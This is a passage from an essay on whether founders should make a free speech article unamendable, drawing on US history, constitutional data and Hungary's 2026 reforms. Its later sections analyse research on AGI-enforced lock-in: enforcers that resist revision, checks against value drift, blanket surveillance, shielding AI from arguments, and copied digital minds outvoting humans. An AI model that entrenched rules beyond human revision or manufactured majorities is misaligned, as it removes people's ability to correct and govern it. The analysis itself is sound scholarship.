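A defender of Article 3 could reply that no majority ever had the right to silence everyone else. But that reply doesn't apply to restrictions that reasonable people may support, such as a limit on election spending. An unamendable rule should therefore be narrow, so that people can still decide most arguments about speech.

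### Which free speech rule should founders fix?

Democracies that claim to protect free speech disagree about what it covers. The United States protects most hate speech under *Brandenburg* and later cases. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to ban war propaganda and some hate speech, including incitement to discrimination. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it entered a reservation that Article 20 did not require it to restrict speech that its constitution protects. The table compares how the two standards would treat some examples.

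| Speech | US rule | The Covenant |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper argues for repealing the free speech article | Protected | Probably protected |
| A speaker tells an angry crowd to attack a nearby mosque now | Not protected | The state must prohibit it |
| A leaflet spreads hatred of a religious group and urges employers not to hire its members | Usually protected | The state must prohibit it |
| A newspaper calls for a war of conquest | Protected | The state must prohibit it |

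The first answer under the Covenant is probable, not certain, because Article 5 says that nothing in the treaty gives anyone a right to do things aimed at destroying the rights it contains. A government might cite this against the editor, although publishing an argument falls far short of destroying anyone's rights.

The two standards conflict most clearly over the leaflet. Ronald Dworkin defended the American position by arguing that the legitimacy of other laws depends on it. If a majority passes a law against discrimination in hiring, he thought, the state can fairly enforce it against bigots only if they had a chance to speak against it beforehand, however offensive their views. If so, hate speech laws weaken the moral authority of the anti-discrimination laws they are meant to support.

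Jeremy Waldron answered in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that bigots can usually make their case in less abusive language, so a narrow hate speech law does little harm to the political process. He argued that members of the targeted group also need a public assurance that they can live and work as equals. They may take less part in politics if posters on their street tell them to leave.

Both arguments concern who can take part in changing the law, so appealing to open procedures doesn't settle which is right. Experience doesn't settle it either, because Canada and Germany have had hate speech laws for decades and the United States has not, yet all three still hold elections and revise their laws. Neither standard seems necessary for a society to keep changing its values.

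Founders who permanently adopted either one would therefore settle a question that free societies still answer differently. The two largely agree on protecting peaceful criticism of the government and its laws, including the free speech article itself, so founders could make that protection permanent and leave hate speech to ordinary legislation. But a later government might define criticism of its leaders as hatred of the nation. The permanent protection would have to cover the critics even then, so somebody would need the authority to decide that the government's definition was false.

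## Have entrenched rights protected people or preserved injustice?

In 1787, the drafters of the US Constitution wrote an amendment rule that barred changes to each state's equal vote in the Senate and, until 1808, to two clauses that protected slavery. The small republic's founders would rather entrench free speech, but they should know that earlier founders used the same device to protect slavery.

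### A shield for the slave trade

The first of the two slavery clauses stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, though it allowed a tax of up to ten dollars on each person. The second required Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population, counting three-fifths of the slaves, so Congress could not put a heavy head tax on slaves alone.

North Carolina, South Carolina and Georgia insisted on keeping the slave trade. The new amendment rule let ten of the thirteen states change the Constitution, so the other ten could have ended the trade without them. John Rutledge of South Carolina told the Constitutional Convention that he could never agree to let states with no stake in slavery alter the articles about it. The delegates then barred amendments to the clause protecting the slave trade until 1808.

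States could still ban the import of enslaved people, and most did. South Carolina had done so in 1787, but it reopened its ports to the trade at the end of 1803, and traders landed roughly 40,000 Africans there over the next four years. The Constitution prevented Congress from banning the trade before 1808. In March 1807 Congress passed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day allowed. The clause did great harm, but it would have done more if it had not had an expiry date.

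### The first Thirteenth Amendment

In 1861 Congress tried to protect slavery indefinitely. Southern states were leaving the Union after Abraham Lincoln's election, and politicians hoped to win them back. According to the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* (2020), a House committee proposed an amendment in January but could not get two-thirds of the House to support it. On 26 February Thomas Corwin of Ohio introduced his own version, which would have barred any future amendment giving Congress the power to abolish or interfere with a state's "domestic institutions", including slavery.

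Both houses of Congress passed the Corwin Amendment within days of each other. It would have become the Thirteenth Amendment, according to the official text, which the Freedmen and Southern Society Project reproduces. Lincoln thought the Constitution already implied that Congress could not touch slavery in the states, so he said in his inaugural address that he had "no objection" to this being made "express and irrevocable", as HistoryNet reports.

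The amendment was badly drafted for its purpose. Like the republic's Article 3, it did not forbid its own repeal. It also restricted only amendments that empower Congress, so an amendment that abolished slavery directly might have been valid. Neither gap mattered, because only a few states ratified the proposed amendment. The Civil War began in April, and in 1865 the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.

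The ordinary amendment rule protected slavery better than Corwin's text would have. Fifteen of the 34 states allowed slavery in 1861, and an amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the states. If those fifteen had stayed united, they could have blocked abolition until the Union had 60 states, and it has 50 today. The Thirteenth Amendment passed in 1865 because the South had lost the war. Eight of the 27 states whose ratifications put it into effect had belonged to the Confederacy, and the president was pressing them to ratify. Like Chile's electoral rules, the amendment procedure looked neutral but had entrenched one side's position.

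### The right to work more than sixty hours

In 1895 New York limited bakery workers to ten hours a day and sixty a week. A court fined Joseph Lochner, a bakery owner in Utica, 50 dollars for letting an employee work longer. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take away anyone's liberty without due process of law, and the majority held that this liberty includes the freedom to buy and sell labour. A state could restrict that freedom to protect health, but the majority did not think baking was dangerous enough to justify a limit on hours.

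In Lochner v. New York (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours as a violation of freedom of contract. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, citing medical evidence about the flour dust that bakers breathe. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, also dissenting, objected that a constitution "is not intended to embody a particular economic theory". Over the next three decades the Court used the same freedom to strike down a minimum wage for women and laws that stopped employers from making workers promise not to join a union. It abandoned the doctrine in 1937, although the text of the Fourteenth Amendment had not changed.

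The doctrine also helped minorities. In 1917 the Court relied on the amendment's protection of liberty and property to strike down a Louisville ordinance that kept black people from moving into mostly white blocks, and in 1923 it did the same to a Nebraska ban on teaching young children in foreign languages. The legal scholar David Bernstein argues in *Rehabilitating Lochner* (2011) that unions and large bakeries backed the hours law partly to hurt small shops run by immigrants. Even if he is right, New York's voters could have repealed a bad hours law by electing different legislators, but they couldn't change the Court's reading of "liberty" that way.

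### Rights for humans only

Later generations might object to human rights themselves because they leave out animals. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues in *From Human Rights to Sentient Rights* (2013) that the usual reasons for giving rights to all humans do not stop at humans. His case can be put in four steps:

1. If basic rights depended on the ability to reason or plan a life, babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities would not have them.
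2. These people do have basic rights, and a better explanation is that they have interests, such as an interest in not suffering.
3. Many animals can suffer, so they have some of the same interests.
4. We should therefore replace the idea of human rights with the rights of all sentient creatures, meaning creatures that can feel.

The rights would depend on the interests. A pig has an interest in not being tortured but none in voting.

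Someone could reject the third or fourth step by arguing that being human matters in itself, or that human interests differ in kind from those of animals. But founders who lock in human rights don't have to decide this. A permanent ban on torturing people leaves the assembly free to ban the torture of pigs too. The conflict comes from rights to do things to animals, such as owning them, experimenting on them or killing them in a religious ritual.

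Under Germany's Basic Law, only other constitutional values can limit artistic and scientific freedom, and for decades animal protection was not one of them. In 2002, two-thirds of both houses of parliament voted to add animals to Article 20a, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life. This amendment might not have been possible if scientific freedom had been unamendable in every detail.

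Courts can also interpret existing law in ways that protect animals. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Belgian bans on slaughtering animals without stunning them first. It accepted concern for animals as part of the "public morals" that may justify limits on religious freedom. But in 2022 New York's highest court refused, by five votes to two, to consider releasing an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo under habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. The court held that this procedure protects humans.

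So human rights can delay animals' claims, but they rule them out only if the founders make the wrong details permanent. A clause saying that only humans may ever hold rights would permanently block Cochrane's proposal, just as Corwin's amendment was meant to block abolition.

### Could people have told a right from a privilege?

Defenders of entrenched rights reply that the slavery clauses protected a privilege. A right to own slaves is a power over other people, so not everyone can have it, whereas everyone can be free from torture at the same time. Founders could entrench only rights that everyone can hold at once.

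People in 1787 could have applied this test. James Madison, who owned slaves, told the Convention that it would be wrong to admit in the Constitution "the idea that there could be property in men". The drafters wrote "such Persons" to avoid the word "slave". They protected the slave trade because they wanted the southern states in the Union, so a better theory of rights might not have changed the result. Founders who need the consent of a powerful group may knowingly entrench a privilege.

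People can also easily get around the test by describing the right differently. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), Chief Justice Roger Taney held that the Constitution protected property in slaves like any other property. Anyone can have a right to property, so the slaveholder's claim passes the test when described this way. It fails only if slaves count among the people who must be able to hold the right.

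*Lochner* is a harder case, because bakers and their employers did have the same freedom of contract. The objection was that their bargaining power was unequal, an argument the judges already knew. In 1898 the Court had upheld an eight-hour day for Utah miners, observing that owners and workers do not stand on an equal footing. Four of the nine justices in *Lochner* voted to uphold the bakery law. The question was clearly disputed in 1905, which was a good reason not to stop voters from deciding it.

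A second check is to ask who bears the burden of a rule and whether they had any say in it. The burden of the 1787 clauses fell on slaves, who had no vote, and the burden of any permanent right to use animals falls on the animals, which can never vote. The check would therefore have flagged slavery in 1787, and it flags the use of animals now. This doesn't prove that anyone has been wronged, and opponents of abortion could use the same check against a permanent right to abortion. But founders can use it without settling those disputes, because failing the check is only a reason to leave a rule open to revision. A ban on torture and the right to criticise the government both pass easily.

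### How long constitutions last

We can't learn from individual cases how entrenchment usually turns out, so political scientists have studied many constitutions together. For *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton collected more than 900 that countries had adopted since 1789 and estimated how various features affect the risk that a country will replace its constitution in a given year. Only half of constitutions last more than 19 years, which is also the term Jefferson recommended.

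At that rate, if the risk were the same every year, about 1 constitution in 38 would reach its hundredth birthday. The risk actually varies a great deal between countries. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), a working paper by the same researchers, treats ambitious leaders as a main threat and finds that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions. Another version of the paper identifies three features that help a constitution survive:

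- **Inclusion:** many groups took part in adopting it, so more of them have a reason to defend it.
- **Flexibility:** people can amend it when circumstances change, instead of replacing it.
- **Specificity:** it goes into detail, so people have settled more of their disputes in advance and can tell when someone breaks the rules.

Norway's 1814 constitution fits the theory well. Parliament can amend it by a two-thirds vote, but an election must take place between the proposal and the vote. Ginsburg and Melton counted 316 amendments in 67 different years, according to The Local. They regard the older US Constitution as an outlier that lacks all three features.

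These results are a warning about Article 3 of the republic, because constitutions that are harder to amend are more likely to be replaced. But the results concern the flexibility of a whole constitution, and Article 3 would freeze only one article. They also can't show that the three features make constitutions last. A country peaceful enough to let every group take part in drafting may be peaceful enough to keep whatever constitution it adopts. The researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as wealth or past instability, but not for all the others.

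A right can also outlast a constitution. France has replaced its constitution many times since the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen, which includes a right to free expression. The 1958 constitution refers to that declaration, and since 1971 the Constitutional Council has used it to strike down laws. For much of the time since 1789, however, no French court would enforce the right against parliament.

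### Do written rights change what governments do?

A right can also stay in a constitution while the government ignores it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech during Stalin's rule. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) tested whether governments respect six political rights more when the constitution includes them. They compared the rights in 186 countries' constitutions with how well each government respected them.

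Simply comparing countries that promise free speech with countries that don't would be misleading, because governments that already respect free speech may be more willing to promise it. Chilton and Versteeg tried to reduce this problem by using the rest of each constitution to estimate how inclined the country was to adopt rights in general. They could then compare countries that had adopted the right in question with similarly inclined countries that had not.

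Chilton and Versteeg found that rights exercised through organisations, such as the rights to form unions and political parties, were associated with better protection, while rights exercised individually mostly were not. *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, which summarises their later book, reports the same pattern across a wider range of rights.

| Right in the constitution | Associated with better outcomes? |
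|---|---|
| Forming unions | Yes |
| Forming political parties | Yes |
| Freedom of religion | Yes |
| Free speech | No |
| Ban on torture | No |
| Freedom of movement | No |
| Education and health care | No |

Their explanation is that people have to enforce a text. If the republic's government bans a union, thousands of members lose something at once, and the union has money and lawyers and can call a strike. A church is in a similar position. A prisoner whom the police have tortured may have no organisation to defend him, and other citizens may be afraid to help or may not care.

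If this is right, a free speech article is unlikely to work on its own, even though free speech and the ban on torture are the rights that founders most want to make permanent. But newspapers, broadcasters and human rights groups are organisations too, so a speech clause might work well where they are strong and badly elsewhere. An average over all countries would hide that difference.

The lack of an average effect may have other explanations. Australians speak freely although their constitution has no general right to free speech, while North Koreans cannot, although theirs guarantees it. Countries like these weaken the overall relationship between text and practice, but they don't show what would happen if Australia added a clause or the United States repealed one. Scores for how well a government respects speech are also rough, which makes small effects hard to detect. And because the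 studies compare constitutions that contain a right with those that don't, they don't test whether an unamendable right works better than one that two-thirds of a parliament can change.

### Amendment rules and amendment habits

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Ginsburg and Melton compared the formal obstacles to amendment, such as the size of the majority required, with how often constitutions were amended across many countries. The obstacles predicted little of the difference in amendment rates. A better predictor was how often a country had amended its previous constitution, which they took as a sign of its "amendment culture", or shared attitudes about whether changing the constitution is normal.

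This helps explain some large differences between countries. A two-thirds requirement can be a serious obstacle where several parties share power and voters dislike tampering with the constitution, but it doesn't stop a party that holds two-thirds of the seats, as El Salvador's governing party showed in 2025.

The study does not prove that founders can ignore the amendment rule. Countries that expect strong pressure for change may choose stricter rules, which could hide the rules' effect in the data. A habit of frequent amendment may also reflect a lasting feature of the country's politics, such as a dominant party, rather than an attitude toward amendment. And a finding about ordinary thresholds is weak evidence about the effect of an outright ban. Still, the choice between 67 votes and 75 probably matters less than founders think.

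### Free expression since 2015

The most recent global figures suggest that written promises of free speech have done little to stop governments from restricting it. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses data from V-Dem, a research project that asks thousands of experts to score countries on many aspects of democracy. The report counts a change over ten years only if the change is at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

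| Aspect of democracy | Improved, 1990 to 2000 | Declined, 1990 to 2000 | Improved, 2015 to 2025 | Declined, 2015 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression | 52 countries | 5 | 11 | 44 |
| Freedom of association | 54 | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Clean elections | 43 | 17 | 7 | 22 |

Freedom of expression declined in more countries than any other aspect of democracy. Nord and colleagues put freedom of expression and the media in the United States at its lowest level in 60 years, although the First Amendment's wording has not changed since 1791. Torture has also become more common as a way to suppress opponents, and the problem has worsened substantially in 33 countries.

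Freedom of association held up better than freedom of expression, as Chilton and Versteeg's theory would predict, though many other things could explain the difference. The figures don't compare countries with and without entrenched speech clauses, and most constitutions promise free expression in some form. The declines might have been worse without those promises.

Expert scores are also disputed. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, show little global decline in democracy, and that experts may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers reject this, partly because leaders can weaken democracy for years before they stop losing elections.

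### Hungary's two-thirds laws

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, entrenched its ordinary policies in Hungary. Fidesz and its ally won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and adopted a new constitution the next year without any opposition votes. The constitution left many subjects to "cardinal laws", which parliament can pass or change only if two-thirds of the members present agree. Hungary had used similar laws since the end of communism to make parties compromise over matters such as courts and elections. Fidesz extended the two-thirds requirement to taxes, pensions and family policy.

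The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011) found more than 50 references to cardinal laws, which need more than a simple majority to pass. The Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, accepted this higher threshold for the core of fundamental rights, guarantees for the courts and parliament's own procedures. But it warned that elections would become pointless if the winners could not change ordinary policy, since democracy depends on a "permanent ability to change".

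An opposition party that later won 120 of the 199 seats could have formed a government, but it could not have changed the cardinal laws on taxes or pensions. A Budget Council of Fidesz appointees could have vetoed its budget. If no budget had passed by the end of March, the president, whom Fidesz had also chosen, could have dissolved parliament. *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) explains that the new government feared this sequence.

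In Hungary's April 2026 election, Péter Magyar's opposition Tisza party won 141 seats, or 71 per cent, with 53 per cent of the vote, according to ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*. Fidesz's own electoral rules helped Tisza. Fidesz had abolished the second round of voting in local districts and given the winners there extra votes for their national lists, the legal scholar Beáta Bakó explains in Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026). These rules favour the largest party, and Fidesz had expected to remain the largest. Nord and colleagues classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy in 2025, meaning that it held elections on unfair terms. Voters could still remove the government, but if Tisza had won fewer seats, it might not have been able to repeal Fidesz's laws.

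The new majority quickly amended the constitution. The June amendment limits prime ministers to eight years in office, including past terms, so Orbán cannot return as prime minister. It also dissolved the Sovereignty Protection Office, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts amendment to Fundamental Law* (2026). Fidesz had created the office to investigate foreign influence, and it had targeted independent media and campaign groups.

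In July, Tisza used its supermajority to pass a second amendment, which reduced the number of subjects that need cardinal laws. A simple majority in parliament, including any that Fidesz may win, can now change tax policy, public finances and the basic pension rules, and the Budget Council has lost its veto. CMS's *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026) notes that this will make legislation easier for future governments without two-thirds of the seats.

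Other parts of the amendment strengthened Tisza's position. It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom parliament had elected under Fidesz, and set an age limit that removes four of the 15 constitutional judges. It also barred people who have served 12 years in parliament from standing again, which Gizińska reports will exclude 22 of the 52 Fidesz members at the next election. Sulyok signed the amendment, although he had argued that no democratic mandate entitles a majority to violate fundamental constitutional principles, according to Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026).

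A defence of the amendment published by Verfassungsblog (2026) calls it an exceptional and temporary step towards restoring the constitutional order. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), lawyers at the human rights group Hungarian Helsinki Committee, are more critical in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, although they think Sulyok's removal could have been justified. They object that the government gave the public only five days to comment and hardly explained why it was removing him. They also point out that the amendment left several restrictions on rights in place, including the power to suspend some people's citizenship, limits on the rights of sexual minorities and the criminalisation of homelessness. The majority could have repealed these by the same vote.

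Magyar has promised a new constitution and wants it to be harder to amend, so that the next party with two-thirds of the seats cannot rewrite the constitution as easily as Fidesz and Tisza did. Fakti's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary* (2026) describes a bill under which the government would write the text, advised by a 40-member council with ten members from the governing party and six from opposition groups in parliament. The public can send proposals about the process until 15 January 2027, and parliament expects to vote on the bill in February. Magyar's party has enough seats to adopt the constitution alone. The government says it intends to hold a referendum to confirm the text but has not set a date.

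## What changes if a constitution can be enforced for thousands of years?

Every constitution so far has relied on people to enforce it, but judges retire, soldiers change sides, and voters adopt beliefs the founders didn't foresee. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could end this reliance on people, and MacAskill restated their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If they are right, the small republic could enforce its free speech article, including any mistakes the founders made in writing it, for thousands of years.

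### Why past regimes ended

The table sets out four common reasons why governments have lost power, and how Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI could remove each.

| Cause | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Japan had almost given up guns, but rearmed after a US fleet arrived in 1853 | A world government, which would have no foreign rivals |
| Succession | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China | AI systems that do not age, and perhaps people who do not either |
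| New technology | Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy | One power so dominant that no invention lets a rival overtake it |
| Revolt | Armies have joined coups or declined to stop them | Loyal AI systems in place of soldiers and officials |

The evidence on succession is mixed. Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the two communist states, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Removing one cause of change may therefore have little effect while the others remain. MacAskill responds to the general lesson of history by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot.

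### An AGI that enforces a constitution

MacAskill imagines that one country, alliance or world government dominates all others after the invention of AGI and wants to keep its constitution forever. It could take four steps:

1. Its engineers train an AGI to understand the constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it.
2. They give the AGI the power to do so. It could run the country itself, or they could design every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI in unclear cases.
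3. They store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, the engineers reload the original AGI to check that the newer ones still have the same goal.

He compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

Copies protect the stored text and the stored AGI from random damage. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of damage each year, and engineers repair damaged copies every year to match the majority. With three copies, the majority will almost certainly be wrong at least once in a million years. With 11 copies, the chance of this happening over the same period is less than 1 in a billion.

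Copying an AGI does not prevent value drift, a change in its goals as it learns. An AGI that enforces a constitution has to learn about new weapons, new laws and new kinds of crime, and some of that learning might change its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting systems often and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For an important decision, the institution could start many fresh copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their answers.

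This matters even if no single power rules the world. MacAskill thinks two countries could sign a treaty that AGI enforces in both, if each could verify that the other's police and military systems would follow the treaty. If the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights had been enforced this way, North Korea's police would have refused to arrest the government's critics.

### How sure are they?

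Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that AGI could preserve detailed values without error and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less certain that AI systems would stay faithful. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift.

They are most confident that a society could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up growth and new technology. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel. If no alien civilisation interferes, they think it more likely than not that a society could last that long, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

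These figures describe what people could do if they tried, and they depend on AGI existing and on somebody solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. A limited solution would be enough, since the enforcers need only human-level ability and a dominant institution could ban less reliable competitors. For the longest periods, most of the world's economic and military powers would also have to agree to set up the institution and arm it. If alignment fails, the three expect AI systems with other goals to take control, so ordinary constitutional politics would probably not continue then either.

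### A court that nobody can pack

Enforcement by an AGI could make rights more secure. El Salvador's governing party was able to replace the constitutional judges, but it could not have replaced an AGI that had copies all over the country, each loyal to the constitution. An AGI could also watch every police cell and protect prisoners who have no organisation to defend them. Reloading the original AGI would stop judges from narrowing a right a little in each case, because it would compare every decision with the right's original scope instead of the last precedent.

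Democracy could survive too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution could prevent revolutions while still letting people change the system by voting. The republic could tell its enforcer to protect the free speech article and carry out any other amendment that passes under Article 2.

But enforcement by machines would remove the last way to change an unamendable clause. Until now, such a clause has lapsed when citizens, judges and soldiers all stopped accepting it. With AGI controlling the police and the army, Article 3 would stay in force even if everyone in the republic rejected it. The republic's founders would therefore need to be far more certain of the article's wording than any previous founders needed to be.

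### Watching for disloyalty

An enforcer can stop only the violations it detects, so in MacAskill's version it has to look for anyone building police or military AI that is not loyal to the constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also consider an extreme version, in which each person has a loyal AGI watching them all the time. They estimate that in 2022, renting roughly the computing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year. At that price, watching 8 billion people for a year would cost about seven times the world's annual output. If the price fell a thousandfold, it would cost about $88 per person a year.

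They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. A dominant institution might only have to prevent rival armies, weapons that could destroy civilisation, and unauthorised departures into space. Preventing those weapons might itself require extensive surveillance, but then any society that wanted to survive would need it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman give another reason for monitoring in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of tentative claims. If conscious minds can run on computers, someone could imprison or torture them on a private machine, so society would need some way to inspect such machines. Bostrom and Shulman suggest an AI inspector that searches the machine, reports whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories of everything else. Anyone could read the inspector's code to check how it works.

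An inspector that forgets would be much better for privacy than a permanent file on every citizen, but it would do less to protect people from a bad definition of crime. If the law made it a crime to plan to weaken the enforcer, the inspector would have to report an editor's private notes for an article against the enforcer. Founders who agree with Germany's Constitutional Court that a core of private life must stay free from surveillance could not also order the enforcer to watch everyone all the time.

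### Blocking arguments to prevent drift

Some arguments might change an AGI's values, just as they change people's. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that a very cautious institution could train simple AI systems to recognise such arguments and keep its other systems away from them. In the extreme case, it could prevent all reasoning that might lead to value drift and halt progress in philosophy, both within the institution and in the rest of the world. Even incoherent values could then last, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence. The three hope few institutions would do this.

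An enforcer that suppressed arguments that might change its values, in order to protect free speech, would defeat its own purpose, because the arguments most likely to change its view of free speech are arguments about free speech, including those of the republic's editor. Mill's reasoning implies that an enforcer that stopped people from refuting its belief would have no right to rely on that belief.

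The republic could let citizens argue about anything while shielding the enforcer from their arguments and showing it only the facts of each case. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution with truly loyal AI systems would have little reason to control ideas, since the population could not threaten it. But speech would then be safe because it could not change the enforced rules, and nothing the editor published could ever reach the system that decides what the free speech article means.

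An enforcer that did reflect might not keep the founders' values. The three accept that institutions that take philosophy seriously could all end up with similar values, perhaps because some moral views are simply correct. If so, founders could lock in a wide range of values only by forbidding some kinds of inquiry. A society that wants moral reflection to continue must therefore accept some uncertainty about where it will lead.

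### Drift or moral progress?

A preserved interpreter removes the flexibility of living interpretation unless the founders build it in. For example, they could ask the AGI to apply the abstract standard of cruelty, as Dworkin would want, instead of their own list of cruel punishments. The AGI would then have to distinguish a better understanding of cruelty from a corrupted one.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose three signs of drift:

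- The new judgment clearly contradicts the original values.
- An earlier version of the system, after hearing a fair summary of the new judgment, is confident that it breaks a rule the earlier version never wanted broken.
- The judgment depends on something that should not matter, such as the order in which the system heard the arguments.

The third is a sensible check on anyone's reasoning, but the second would also flag much moral progress. Suppose Canada had preserved the minds of the people who wrote its 1867 constitution and told them in 1929 that women could sit in the Senate. Many would probably have called this a departure from their rules, and an institution that trusted their reaction would have reset the judges who ruled that way. The paper acknowledges that its methods would suppress changes that come from reflection as well as changes nearly everyone would want to avoid.

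### Manufacturing a majority

Even if the enforcer counts every vote correctly, someone might be able to create extra voters by copying digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can be copied quickly, so digital minds could have several centuries' worth of population growth in a fraction of a human lifetime. *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong post, asks what would happen to "one person, one vote" if human minds could also be run as software and copied.

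Suppose the republic has 10 million human voters, all of whom want to keep free speech, and one digital mind that wants to abolish it. If the mind and its copies double in number every month, there will be almost 17 million of them after two years. They could win the referendum that Article 2 requires and elect the assembly members. Raising the threshold to three-quarters would delay them by one month.

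In *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses a similar case in which a rich man creates a million AI duplicates just in time for them to register for an election. A waiting period would help at first. He considers eighteen years excessive for minds that are already mature, but thinks seven years, a typical wait for immigrants seeking citizenship, could still lead to chaos after a few elections. In the republic, a seven-year wait would postpone the takeover from the second year to the ninth.

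Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either regulate the creation of such minds or change the rule of one person, one vote. One of their suggestions is to limit the political power of illegally copied minds, which would reduce the incentive to make them. Yet they think that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Under that suggestion, some blameless people would have less political power than others of equal moral status because of how someone made them.

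If founders permanently fixed equal votes for all persons before anyone could copy a mind, the enforcer would later face two bad options. It could count the copies as persons, which would let whoever owns the most computers control the republic, or it could deny that they are persons. Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of speech would also need adapting, because an AI might be far more persuasive than any human speaker. The change would resemble the limits some countries put on what billionaires can spend on election campaigns.

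There are subtler methods than copying. MacAskill expects that a dictator with AGI would not have to force people to obey, because engineers could design new citizens who sincerely support the regime. The regime would then not need censors or surveillance. A well-meaning democracy could do something similar by ensuring that each new generation shares its parents' moral views. Everyone could still speak and vote freely, but the society's values would hardly change.

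### Assistants that remember old values

AI might slow changes in people's values without anyone intending it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, modelled a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant learns its user's values from past behaviour, and its advice pulls the user back towards them. For one person, the model has two equations:

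d*V*/d*t* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

d*M*/d*t* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

*V* stands for the person's values, *M* for the assistant's record of them, and *E* for the values that would serve people best in current conditions. In the first equation, the person's values move towards *M* with strength *α* and towards *E* with strength *w*. In the second, the record updates at speed *λ*.

If conditions change at a steady rate, the person ends up following them with a constant delay of (1 + *α*/*λ*)/*w* time steps. Any fixed *α* above zero lengthens this delay, and a stronger pull lengthens it more. But the assistant's record trails the person by the same amount however strong the pull is, so users get no warning that a stronger pull is delaying them more.

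In an extension of the model, institutions follow public opinion and public opinion adapts to institutions, so each slows the other. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". The table shows results from their formulas with *w* = 0.05 and *λ* = 0.1, the standard settings in their simulations. The last column also assumes that institutions respond to opinion at a rate of 0.05.

| Assistant's pull (*α*) | People's delay | Speed of social change, compared with outside pressure |
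|---|---|---|
| 0 (no assistant) | 20 steps | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 1/7 |

Another simulation introduced an extreme, sudden change in conditions. People whose assistants had a weak pull on them recovered quickly, but those whose assistants had a strong pull remained poorly adapted to the new conditions. They kept using the assistants because the advice still matched their own outdated values.

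If the developers also pull every assistant towards a fixed constitution, people never fully adapt, even if conditions stop changing. Suppose two communities need values of +1 and −1, the constitution is set at 0, and neither community influences the other. With *α*, *λ* and the constitution's pull on the assistants all at 0.1, the communities end up at +½ and −½. If conditions kept moving away from the constitution, people's values would follow at only half the speed, so the gap between the values they have and the values they need would grow without limit.

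The model's weak point on rights is *E*, which makes whatever suits current conditions the right direction, so a society that adapts to a dictatorship counts as a success. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that attachment to older values might protect people when human rights are being eroded. Their remedy for stagnation is an assistant whose pull weakens when its user falls behind. During a panic over terrorism, that assistant would stop supporting free speech when its support was most needed.

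The model also has no births or deaths, so it applies at most within one generation. It describes one way AI could slow moral change and gives a reason to worry about assistants that update slowly. But we can't use it to estimate how strong the effect would be in a real society, let alone over thousands of years.

### Mistakes that every copy shares

Copies and majority votes correct errors only when different copies make different errors. Suppose the republic's AGI enforcer has learned that punishment means fines and prison, and has never considered that cutting someone off from all communication could also be a punishment. If the government disconnects the editor, every copy of the AGI will find no violation, and so will the reloaded original, because it had the same flaw from the start.

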